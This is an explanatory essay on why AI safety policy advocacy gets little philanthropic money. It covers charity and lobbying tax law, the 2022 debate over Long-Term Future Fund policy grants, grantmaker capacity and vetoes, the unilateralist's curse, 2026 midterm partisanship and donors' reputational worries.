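British charity law has no equivalent of the 501(h) scale. In England and Wales, an organisation can't be a charity if its purpose is political, which includes changing the law. In 1981, a court refused charitable status to a trust that Amnesty International had created, partly because the trust aimed to change the laws of other countries.

A charity may campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purpose. A charity that educates the public about AI could ask MPs to make accident reporting compulsory, but a group founded only to get that law passed couldn't register as a charity. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, allows a charity to put all its resources into political activity for a time, as long as this doesn't become the reason it exists. Charities may never support a party or candidate,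 and election law can restrict their campaigning before a vote. Parliament has separate rules on funding all-party parliamentary groups.

British donors also have a tax reason to prefer charities. Under Gift Aid, a donor who pays income tax at 45% can get £1,000 to a charity at a net cost of £550. At the same cost to the donor, an organisation that isn't a charity would get only £550, so the tax penalty is larger than in the American cash example.

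Cross-border grants need more checks. Americans generally can't deduct gifts made directly to a foreign charity, so they often give through a US charity that can pass the money on. A US foundation must either establish that the foreign group is equivalent to a US public charity or supervise the grant as it would one to a 501(c)(4). A British charity that had put most of its resources into political activity might fail the equivalence test, even if it had followed British law. A British charity sending money abroad must take reasonable steps to ensure that the money is used for charitable purposes, or the charity can lose tax relief. People who use foreign money to lobby in the US may also have to register with the government under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers some people who act for foreign interests.

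### How much the tax rules matter

A writer who urged donors to support lobbying in 2026 thinks the funding gap is widest between 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s, so individual donors could do more good by giving to 501(c)(4)s, even though they can't deduct those gifts.

Michael, a commenter, replied that advocacy charities are short of money too. Michael's examples included PauseAI US and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems and explains it to policymakers and the public. Both can take deductible gifts and foundation grants. Michael said they were short of money because most big funders dislike advocacy about catastrophic AI risk, with a few exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The writer agreed that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than legal form, but still thought that legal form determines who else can give.

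Neither of them had data on how much money these groups needed, but the better-known cases fit Michael's view. Americans for Responsible Innovation received large grants from Coefficient Giving for both its charity and its 501(c)(4), and Public First Action raised tens of millions of dollars as a 501(c)(4). PauseAI US was looking for money despite being a charity. If tax status were the main obstacle, the charities would be more likely to be well funded and the 501(c)(4)s to be short of money.

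The tax penalty also seems too small to explain by itself why direct advocacy receives so little money. In the cash example, a deduction lowers the cost of giving by about a third. Donors would have to be extremely sensitive to cost for that difference alone to hold direct advocacy to 2.5% of AI safety spending, the best guess for its share.

Tax law probably matters most to large groups that mainly lobby, and to donors whose money is already in a foundation or donor-advised fund. It gives donors less reason to turn down a charity with a $300,000 budget, which can spend a fifth of that on lobbying.

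## Why funders find policy applicants hard to judge

A funder can check in a few minutes whether a group is a charity, but needs much longer to judge whether three people in Washington could get Congress to act on AI accidents. For years most AI safety funders had few staff who had worked with legislators, so they relied on applicants' seniority and outside advice. The best record of how this worked is a 2022 argument about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), in which the fund's managers answered a critic in unusual detail.

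### Sam Hilton's complaint

In August 2022, Sam Hilton posted *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name weeatquince (2022). Hilton argued that the fund invited applications for policy work but rarely funded them, especially for new projects. The fund's public reports showed one grant for influencing policy, which had gone to Hilton in 2019 for an existing British parliamentary group. When Hilton asked, the fund mentioned at least one more that it hadn't written up.

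Hilton knew of five policy applications that the LTFF had rejected, without having looked for them. One came from someone at an established think tank, three from groups that wanted to start think tanks, and one from a group planning a mass campaign. All five applicants seemed competent to Hilton, and one later got money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that funded many effective altruist projects until it collapsed that November.

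The reasons applicants reported for their rejections were often hard to act on. Some heard that the fund saw serious risks in their project but couldn't say what the risks were. Others heard that the managers wanted to fund them but an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. The fund also told applicants that new policy projects were too risky, or that a successful one would be hard to shut down if the managers later turned against it.

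Hilton called all this circumstantial and accepted that the rejected projects might have done more harm than good. The five rejections are indeed weak evidence by themselves. In 2020 the LTFF funded 34 of its 211 applications, or 16%, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023). At that rate, five applications picked at random would all fail 42% of the time:

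(1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.42

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF accepted 30% of applications, so five chosen at random would all have been rejected 17% of the time. Hilton's sample wasn't random, since people may be more likely to tell a colleague about a rejection that puzzled them. LTFF staff gave better evidence when they told Hilton that they set a higher bar for policy work than for other grants.

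### What the fund's managers said

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), confirmed this in her reply to Hilton. The fund regularly supported policy research, but her bar for projects that dealt with policymakers was much higher, and she thought it should be. She was speaking for herself, but suspected that many of the other managers agreed.

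Bergal could think of three grants in the past year for projects that dealt with policymakers, two of them new. Her fellow manager Linchuan Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, said the fund made about 250 grants in 2022, so these three would have been roughly 1% of a year's total. Hilton was pleased because three was more than in earlier years.

Bergal worried that policy projects could do harm, for example by making an issue partisan, but she also doubted that the ones she had rejected would have done much good. Many of those were about AI, and she didn't think the field had good proposals for policymakers yet. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, had similar doubts. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives the example of tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might hand the lead to countries with lower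 safety standards. A funder this unsure whether a policy would help has little reason to pay for a campaign for it, even if the campaigners are good at their jobs.

Hilton replied a few weeks later that there was no shortage of policy asks, citing a database of more than 250 proposals for reducing existential risks. None of the rejected applications that Hilton knew about had focused on AI. The two had largely been talking about different projects, which neither could name in public, so readers could not tell who was right about the projects' quality.

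Oliver Habryka, another manager, had broader doubts about policy work. Habryka didn't think it had produced any real successes for the long-term future, and had heard from many people in policy that it was hard to think clearly inside government. Habryka also considered plans to get allies into government somewhat uncooperative. When a commenter suggested the reduction of lead pollution as a success, Habryka agreed it was a good candidate but noted that nobody had entered politics with longtermist aims to achieve it.

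Hilton described facing these doubts as an applicant, in an hour of questions about whether all policy work was a waste of time. Habryka, who asked the questions, called this a caricature and said that AI safety researchers got similar questions. Bergal had picked Habryka for the interview because she expected Hilton to be open to a frank discussion. She thought such questions might put off future allies if other applicants were asked them. Habryka had been the main evaluator for almost none of the fund's policy applications, so Habryka's scepticism probably explains few of the rejections, and Bergal's higher bar probably explains more.

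### Why checking a policy plan takes so much work

Knowledge of one political institution often doesn't carry over to another. A former Senate aide could probably tell whether the accident-reporting campaign had chosen the right committee, but might know little about how the Department of Defense buys software or what a British minister's advisers want to read. Jordan Schneider, a commenter on Hilton's post, suggested that funders hire more managers with policy experience, but added that someone who knew Congress might still be unable to judge a project aimed at the executive branch or another country. Zhang replied that this made the problem harder, because the fund already had trouble finding people who shared its aims, had good judgement and policy experience, and couldn't do more good in another job. One such person would be able to judge only some of its applications.

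Results take a long time to appear, and much of the evidence is private. If Congress passed an accident-reporting law after three years, dozens of groups might claim some credit. According to Habryka, nearly all policy applicants asked the LTFF not to publish anything about their grants, and the fund often referred good applicants to private donors. Julian Hazell writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that many of the most impressive successes he knows of from two and a half years at Coefficient Giving are too sensitive to describe. New grantmakers therefore can't learn much about policy work by reading about old grants. A research paper's effect on catastrophic risk is no easier to measure, but other researchers can at least read the paper and judge its quality.

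Asking experts helps less than it might because they disagree. Bergal found that people in policy disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good, so it mattered a great deal whom she asked. After hundreds of hours of discussion, Habryka had the impression that most people are pessimistic about most kinds of policy work but optimistic about one particular kind. An applicant's chances may then depend on whether the adviser favours the kind of work the applicant does.

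These checks take about as long for a small grant as for a large one. Hazell made a rough estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that may well have been good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. In late 2025, Coefficient expected new policy advisers who focused on grantmaking to direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, a job notice. Hazell spent about two-thirds of the job on grants, which would be 1,200 hours of an 1,800-hour year. An adviser who kept to that pattern and directed $20 million would have to move:

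$20 million ÷ 1,200 hours ≈ $16,700 an hour

At that pace, a funder could spend 300 hours on a $5 million grant, 18 hours on the $300,000 accident-reporting campaign, and an hour and a half on a $25,000 pilot project. But calling a few congressional aides and former employers might take ten hours regardless of the grant's size. EA Funds says that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small.

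The LTFF did make small grants, but with very little staff time. One of its managers estimated in Zhang's thread that the fund ran on the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. With 878 applications in a year, that left about three hours for each. Most managers had other jobs and worked for the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week, and by 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications before the chair looked them over. Three hours may be enough to judge a researcher whose papers the manager has already read, but it is hardly enough to find the right former aide and arrange a call.

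### Seniority as a shortcut

Funders who can't judge a plan can still look at who is proposing it. Hilton had the impression that funders wanted new policy projects to come from people they knew well, with perhaps 20 years' experience. Bergal thought 20 years was too high, but said policy experience had been an important factor in her decisions and she was much more likely to fund senior applicants, other things being equal. The model was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank with a very senior founder. Habryka described its grant from Open Philanthropy as the funder's largest up to then.

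According to Hilton, people who worked in policy thought that the choice of project and the plan for managing its risks mattered more than seniority. Senior people often brought political baggage. A former Republican official, for example, might get meetings with half of Congress but have trouble with the other half. Junior people could work without attracting attention. Seniority is still informative, because someone who has spent ten years in Congress has former colleagues the funder can call and has probably learned which requests annoy an office.

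Neither side offered data on whether senior founders do better. In research, funders have sometimes done well by backing people with little experience. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on the example of MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers. It was a side project run by some students when it got $250,000 in 2019. Within a year or two, MATS could show whether its fellows were doing good research. A young policy group would need longer to prove itself, so funders are more tempted to judge it by its founders' seniority, and it is harder for them to find out whether seniority predicts success.

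### When several advisers can each say no

Bergal often relied heavily on outside advisers when a policy application was borderline, and gave more weight to those whose judgement she trusted. She thought this was fair to others working in policy, because one badly run project could damage their work. She also confirmed that the fund had sometimes rejected projects because of an individual's comments, without telling the applicant what the comments were or who had made them. This protected people who spoke frankly, but gave the applicant no chance to correct a mistake.

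Hilton worried that if a nervous fund manager asked several experts and let any of them block a grant, the experts might object to different things and between them reject almost everything. Suppose each expert independently rejects a good project with probability 0.3. The chance that a good project survives *n* experts is then 0.7ⁿ, which is 70% with one expert, 49% with two and 34% with three.

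Vetoes also stop bad projects, so the calculation needs a second number. If each adviser rejects a bad project with probability 0.6, the results are:

| Rule | Good projects that survive | Bad projects that survive |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 70% | 40% |
| Two advisers, either can veto | 49% | 16% |
| Three advisers, any can veto | 34% | 6% |
| Three advisers, majority decides | 78% | 35% |

The majority rule works best if good and bad projects are equally common and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good. In that case, a third veto does more harm than it prevents. If a bad project does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the three-adviser veto does better than the other rules in the table. A funder who is very afraid of harm can reasonably prefer vetoes, but it should expect to lose most of the good projects too.

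The figures assume that advisers decide independently. If they all objected to the same projects, a second or third adviser would change nothing and 70% of good projects would still survive. Real advisers fall in between, and the disagreement Bergal described suggests that extra vetoes would have had some effect.

Habryka replied that the LTFF rarely consulted more than one or two experts, and that he would be surprised if the effect was large. One enthusiastic fund manager was generally enough for a grant, and colleagues needed a strong reason to block it. But Habryka conceded that the fund probably wouldn't support a policy project if the expert it asked was negative, and that it might ask more experts about policy than about other subjects. Hilton didn't know whether the worry had ever been true of the fund. With one or two advisers and the numbers above, the fund would have lost between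 30% and 51% of good policy projects at this stage, which is a lot but not enough to explain a near-total absence of grants.

### The argument about grantmakers' backgrounds

A commenter called aogara pointed out that all four managers listed on the LTFF's website had computer science degrees and no policy experience. Open Philanthropy's two staff on AI governance hadn't worked in government or policy organisations either. Zhang said the website was out of date, and Bergal said the missing manager was Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns.

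Zhang still disagreed with the reasoning behind the criticism, arguing that people with policy backgrounds might be no keener on policy projects than computer scientists. Zhang, for example, had more forecasting experience than the other managers but was no more optimistic about forecasting grants. And even if a manager with policy experience were keener, that wouldn't show that the extra grants were good. aogara answered that people who chose to work in policy would usually think better of it than outsiders who doubted that it could work at all.

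The LTFF's own advisers had worked in policy, and some evidently recommended against policy projects, which gives Zhang's view some support. Policy experience might still improve decisions even if it didn't lead to more grants, because someone who knows Congress can reject a weak plan for the right reasons and tell the applicant what to fix.

Kagan had left by the time Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023. Zhang wanted the next chair to have deep technical knowledge, particularly of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and the fund didn't make policy experience a priority. This made sense because the fund gave more grants in alignment than in any other technical field, but it also meant that policy applicants would probably still depend on outside advisers.

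In 2025, the former director of the Center for AI Policy extended the criticism to five AI safety funders, using staff members' public biographies to count their political experts and researchers. People with several years of political work counted as full experts, and those with less counted as fractions of one. The total was equivalent to 5 political experts and 19 researchers, and only one person clearly qualified as a full expert. The former director also found no AI safety grantmaker who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

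The count left out outside advisers and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. The former director had heard that many of the advisers were quite junior, such as people on their first fellowship in Congress. Several of the five funders had also turned down the former director's group. The ratio of almost four to one is probably about right for permanent staff, since their biographies are public, but it doesn't show that the researchers made worse decisions or that political experts would have funded more advocacy.

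### Who decides in 2026

Coefficient Giving has since hired people with much more policy experience. In July 2026, it announced that Caleb Watney would take over its grants for US AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Coefficient had funded when it was just starting. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the US grants, keeps AI governance and international policy. He joined Coefficient in 2015 after leading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and worked as a research analyst before moving to grantmaking (Coefficient Giving, *Luke Muehlhauser*).

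Other new staff fill gaps that critics had pointed out. Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* describes a policy adviser who came from the office of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, where he had worked on a bipartisan AI task force. Muehlhauser's team now includes a former British civil servant who worked on data centres (Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*) and a grantmaker from a climate foundation (Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright*). When Coefficient sought policy advisers in late 2025, it wanted a record of changing federal policy and typically at least five years' experience, but didn't ask for grantmaking experience.

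These hires make Coefficient better able to judge a plan for Congress, but checking a small grant still takes just as much work. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a notice from the summer of 2026, says new grantmakers will each allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Watney's team also looks for gaps itself, so the three accident-reporting campaigners might do well if it were looking for a group like theirs. If they approached the team instead, they would compete for its time with grants ten or twenty times as large.

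Smaller projects can apply to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time staff should have more time for each application. Its head, Lowe Lundin, has worked in venture capital and led AI grantmaking at another foundation. EA Funds' director, Loïc Watine, was chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, a charity that studies ways to reduce poverty. Their published biographies mention no work in a legislature or as a lobbyist. The fund is looking mainly for initiative and knowledge of the AI field in its next grantmaker, so it will probably need outside advisers for policy applications, as the LTFF did.

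Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started, handles disagreement differently. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. No evaluator seems to have a veto. If one evaluator ranked the accident-reporting campaign first and a donor had given that evaluator enough weight, the campaign could get funded even if Habryka and everyone else ranked it last. The donor would still need to know which evaluators understood Congress.

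## How policy work could do harm, and how funders weigh it

Asya Bergal set a higher bar for policy work at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) partly because she thought a bad project could leave its cause worse off. In the 2022 thread that Sam Hilton started as weeatquince, she listed four ways this could happen. Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several effective altruist funders, answered them one by one the next day, and Bergal replied two days later. By the end they agreed that two of the harms were unlikely. They mainly disagreed about how much good the rejected projects could have done.

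### Pushing a bad policy

Advocates can get a law passed that makes things worse. If the three accident-reporting campaigners persuaded Congress to make AI companies publish every accident, some companies might stop looking for accidents. Federal laws are also hard to undo. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy wrote in 2025 that Congress has historically passed less than one full repeal per two-year term, and suggested putting expiry dates into AI bills.

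Moss replied that a small group can't pass a bad law by itself. Industry lobbyists, think tanks, journalists and agency staff all try to influence the same decision, and a proposal rarely becomes law without support from many of them. Needing that support often weakens good ideas, but it also exposes bad ones to people with different interests.

The British Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which never became law, would have given public bodies new duties towards future generations. Some effective altruists supported it, but Larks and John_Myers (2022), who shared its aims, warned in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* that it could "significantly damage" welfare as drafted. The effective altruist most involved in the campaign accepted that there was no compelling evidence that the bill would work as planned, but called the warning overstated and said Parliament wouldn't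 pass it as drafted.

However, a process that stops most bad proposals will also stop many good ones. Moss's argument therefore shows that a typical policy grant has less effect, good or bad, but not whether the good outweighs the harm. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to a harmful law, but pointed out that the risk was higher with people who were unusually good at getting things done. More capable campaigners are more likely to get a bad policy passed, so the funder has to check the policy as well as the people.

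### Making an issue partisan

If one party adopts a cause, the other may oppose it for that reason, and laws then pass only when the first party has enough votes on its own. A policy group could start this by working mainly with one party's offices or by publicly attacking the other party.

Moss thought election campaigns were much more likely than ordinary advocacy to make an issue partisan, and cited Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in 2022 on effective altruist themes with support from two of the largest Democratic donors. Moss called the campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had ever taken on. Longtermism still hadn't become a partisan issue, but this was a weak test, as Moss partly acknowledged, because Flynn lost the Democratic primary and never faced a Republican. Bergal agreed that most policy grants were very unlikely to make an issue partisan. The 2026 midterms have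 since provided much more evidence.

### Poor impressions and occupied space

Bergal remained more concerned about the other two harms. One was that a clumsy group could convince policymakers that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic or unpleasant to work with. Moss thought funders could easily avoid this, and that a group with an off-putting leader would make so little progress that it would waste the funder's money without doing much damage. Moss also expected media coverage and credible allies, including several billionaires, to shape policymakers' opinions more than one small group could.

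Bergal answered that people who want to meet policymakers often manage it, and leave an impression whether or not their policy advances. She was probably right. The Center for AI Policy's former director estimated that an average congressional aide might have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and one bad meeting could use it all up. But Congress has thousands of aides, and many soon change jobs, so the damage from a few bad meetings should be small. Billionaire allies turned out to be a bigger danger. FTX collapsed three months after this discussion, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, embarrassed the cause far more than a small policy group could have.

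Bergal still worried that a mediocre group could crowd out a better one. Moss said this could happen with any new organisation, and that policymakers already deal with so many groups that one more would hardly matter. Bergal replied that the main problem was that other people who shared the group's aims might think someone was already doing the work, or feel awkward about not joining the existing project. She had seen this happen with other effective altruist projects.

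The former Center for AI Policy employee argued that one group can create openings for the next. For example, Representative Bill Foster came to a demonstration day that the group held, and later attended other events on AI safety. Foster may have been interested anyway, and the example concerns a policymaker's attention, whereas Bergal worried that people would decide not to start a group. Her concern seems reasonable, but a funder can easily reduce the risk by saying it would consider funding a second group.

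### Why the quality of the policy ask matters most

Moss complained that at least three effective altruist grantmakers judged risks by general impression, without estimating how likely each harm was or comparing it with the possible benefits. Bergal said the LTFF did not have much time to make such estimates and should save them for projects that could do an unusual amount of good. She said none of the projects she remembered rejecting were in that group, because she doubted the policies they called for.

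Some invented numbers show why those doubts matter more than the list of harms. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law worth +100, in arbitrary units, and a 5% chance of doing harm worth −60. Its expected value is:

(10% × 100) − (5% × 60) = 10 − 3 = +7

If the law would be worth only +10, the same campaign with the same risks has a negative expected value:

(10% × 10) − (5% × 60) = 1 − 3 = −2

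Halving the risk of harm would raise the weaker campaign's value only to −0.5. The stronger campaign would still be worth +1 if its risk of harm tripled to 15%. Funders also have other uses for their money. If a research study at the same price were worth +4, it would be worth less than the stronger campaign but more than the weaker one, even if the weaker one carried no risk.

The example treats success and harm as separate events, but a bad law does harm only if the campaign succeeds. Suppose instead that the campaign has a 10% chance of passing its law, and the funder thinks the law is good with probability *q*. A good law is worth +100 and a bad one −60:

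Expected value = 10% × [100*q* − 60(1 − *q*)]

The campaign's value is positive only if *q* is above 0.375. At *q* = 0.3 it is −1.2, and hiring campaigners who are twice as likely to succeed lowers it to −2.4. Bergal's doubts about AI policy asks were therefore a stronger reason for rejecting projects than the four harms she described.

### The unilateralist's curse

An applicant rejected by one funder can try another, and a small project may need only one to agree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how this can go wrong even if every funder cares only about the common good. Each funder estimates a project's value with some error. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic funder thinks it is worth supporting, and the more funders there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly overestimates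 it. One of the paper's examples is the release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many people could have done and which went ahead because one of them, Thomas Austin, thought it was a good idea.

Let *V* be the project's true value, *N* the number of funders, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a funder's error is below *x*. If the project is harmful, the chance that at least one funder supports it is:

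P = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. A single funder would support it 16% of the time. With four funders, the chance that at least one supports it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

If every funder can block a project, the opposite happens and the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same problem with the sign reversed. With five funders and the same errors, the results are:

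| Rule | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can approve it | 58% | Over 99% |
| All five must approve it | Under 1% | 42% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |

A majority vote does best overall, but separate funders seldom vote together. They could share their reasons, though that is difficult when policy applicants want secrecy. Each funder can also be more cautious on its own. In one version of the model, projects have an average value of 0 and vary about as much as funders' estimates differ from the truth. A lone funder should support any project it estimates above 0. If two funders could each fund a project alone, both should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four funders the threshold rises to 1.

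This gives funders a reason to be more careful about policy work than their own estimates suggest, but only if other funders are likely to approve the same work. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if a group is already biased against acting alone, more conformity makes the bias worse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to them, lists many things that already hold people back, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding. It concludes that people who want to stop a project should point to specific harms. A commenter on the essay added that agreement means little if everyone gets their opinion from the same person. If four funders ask the same former aide about the accident-reporting campaign, four rejections may reflect one person's judgement.

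In 2022, some funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were fairly open to policy work, but the LTFF set a high bar and Hilton had heard that new policy projects struggled to get money elsewhere too. If that was typical, cautious funders may well have been more likely to turn down good projects than a single over-optimistic funder was to back bad ones. That may be changing, because many AI company employees now have enough money to start a lobbying group without asking anyone, and each new donor raises *N*.

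### What it costs to turn a project down

Hilton and Moss both thought funders paid too little attention to what would happen if they did nothing. Hilton's example was Covid, when governments suddenly needed advice about pandemics and a group that had failed to get money the year before couldn't provide any.

AI policy has moments like this too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal group called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026 and asked the official Emil Michael to set up ways to report AI incidents. The three accident-reporting campaigners would have wanted to meet Michael's staff that month. If they had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund instead, they would have waited six to eight months for the round to finish.

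Moss asked who would get a policymaker's attention if a funder turned a group down. In AI policy, it might well be someone from the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that industry super PACs wanted to punish lawmakers who pushed for state AI rules. A legislator who hears only from these groups may think that nobody will mind if an AI safety bill fails.

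Too little money can also make a project riskier. Hilton pointed out that a group could use a grant to reduce its risks, for example by hiring someone good at communications. If a nervous funder gives the three campaigners half of what they ask for, they might answer journalists badly because nobody has time to prepare. Some projects may also make other people's work safer. Hilton believed that one project, which helped academics deal with policymakers, had reduced risks overall.

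These costs can change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress will pass a weak law that overrides better state laws, which would be worth −60, and that the campaign would cut this chance to 15%:

5% × 60 = +3

Adding this to the campaign with the weaker policy ask would raise it from −2 to +1. The gain disappears if another group would have opposed the law just as well. A bad campaign can also do more damage at urgent moments, because legislators have less time to find its mistakes. The harm from inaction is therefore a good reason to decide quickly and to fund groups before a crisis, but it usually doesn't make a poor policy ask worth supporting.

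### Whether good policy asks now exist

In 2022, even people who supported policy work had doubts about AI policy. Zhang, at the LTFF, thought people were much more confused about what to ask for on AI than on biosecurity. In two years of British policy work, Hilton had never run out of low-risk things to ask for on AI, such as caution in military uses, but thought these requests had only a very small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe.

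In Hilton's rough estimates, AI risks seemed about three times as likely as biological and unknown risks, but British policy work could address the others about six times as easily. On those figures, the same effort would do twice as much good if directed at biological and unknown risks. The database of proposals that Hilton had cited therefore only partly answered Bergal. It showed that advocates had plenty of proposals, but not that the ones on AI were valuable enough.

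Since then, several AI proposals have become law. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. Small advocacy groups helped with both laws. The Secure AI Project, which works in state legislatures, co-sponsored the Californian bill and worked closely with the New York bill's authors.

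The accident-reporting campaigners could now show a congressional aide the text of two state laws. They could also cite public support for going further. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for AI developers.

A law's passage shows that legislators can understand and accept a proposal, but not that the proposal makes a catastrophe less likely. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A disclosure law may do less good than a stricter one but be easier to pass. In the units used above, a law worth +40 with a 25% chance of passing has the same expected benefit as one worth +100 with a 10% chance.

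State laws may also have made the campaigners' request less valuable. If the largest companies already report incidents to California, a federal reporting law would add less now than in 2022, though it could still bring reports to the agencies best able to act on them. Bergal's general claim that AI policy lacked good concrete proposals is much weaker now, but a funder still needs to ask what a particular law would add.

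### Whether AI has become a partisan issue

Most American voters, across party lines, want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% support overall, up six points since December 2025. Support was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents.

Before the midterms, polls differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small lead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. The two polls would probably have agreed if voters had clearly trusted one party more.

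The election campaign was more partisan. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them. But opposition to data centres crossed party lines. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, of which the industry lost 40, and finds that populists on the left and right were on the same side.

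AI safety donors had tried to keep both parties involved. Public First's network supported Democrats and Republicans. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, but most of the Republicans lost, so the network will have more Democratic than Republican allies in the new Congress.

Two other super PACs that the press usually counts on the safety side were openly partisan. Gage describes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as trying to make the AI industry's money toxic and make Democrats the party that stands up to it. Guardrails Alliance gets money from teachers' unions and AI industry employees, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps to lead Tomorrow Together. The two groups targeted ten candidates in the general election, including one senator targeted by both. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and all ten lost. Gage warns that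 many of these Republicans might have lost anyway, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year.

AI has become more partisan in elections than among voters, and small policy groups seem to have had little to do with it. Data centres, a good year for Democrats and tens of millions of dollars in campaign spending are more plausible causes. This supports Moss's view that election campaigns are more likely than policy advocacy to make an issue partisan. It also suggests that funders couldn't have kept AI out of party politics by refusing to fund small advocacy groups.

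The risk still matters for new grants, because a federal law needs either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A group identified with Democrats could win the votes of most of Congress and still get no law. The risk depends heavily on what the group asks for. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A campaign for accident reports could mostly avoid that disagreement, unlike a campaign to slow AI development.

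## How reputation and politics shape what large donors fund

A donor can believe that a policy group would do more good than harm and still turn it down because of how the grant would look. In AI policy, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's worries about this matter most, because they have provided most of the money. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from several kinds of work, partly for reputational reasons. Political attacks on AI safety donors have become much fiercer since then, but there is little sign that donors as a group have given less.

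### Three kinds of reputational damage

A grant can damage the donor's reputation. In 2019, Moskovitz and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In the comments on Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz wrote that the grant had paid for unrelated work and that he hadn't voted for Boudin. Many people in the city held the couple responsible anyway, and a public statement helped only a little. Better vetting might not have prevented this, since the group supported Boudin only after receiving the grant.

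A grant to one group can also damage trust in others that the donor supports. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was an early backer of OpenAI. It later became the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks for a year or two, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, and warned that the network's focus on an AI apocalypse might benefit the leading AI companies tied to it. A reader who posted the article on the forum, under the title *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, took it to mean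 that the fellows might sympathise with those companies because of their funder.

Finally, association with a donor can hurt a group that it funds. After FTX collapsed in 2022, some groups had to return grants from its Future Fund. Organisations hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff still have FTX in mind, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Other groups avoid the problem by declining the money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a 2024 forum post by Benjamin Todd, mentions many think tanks outside the US, probably more than 20 in all, that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

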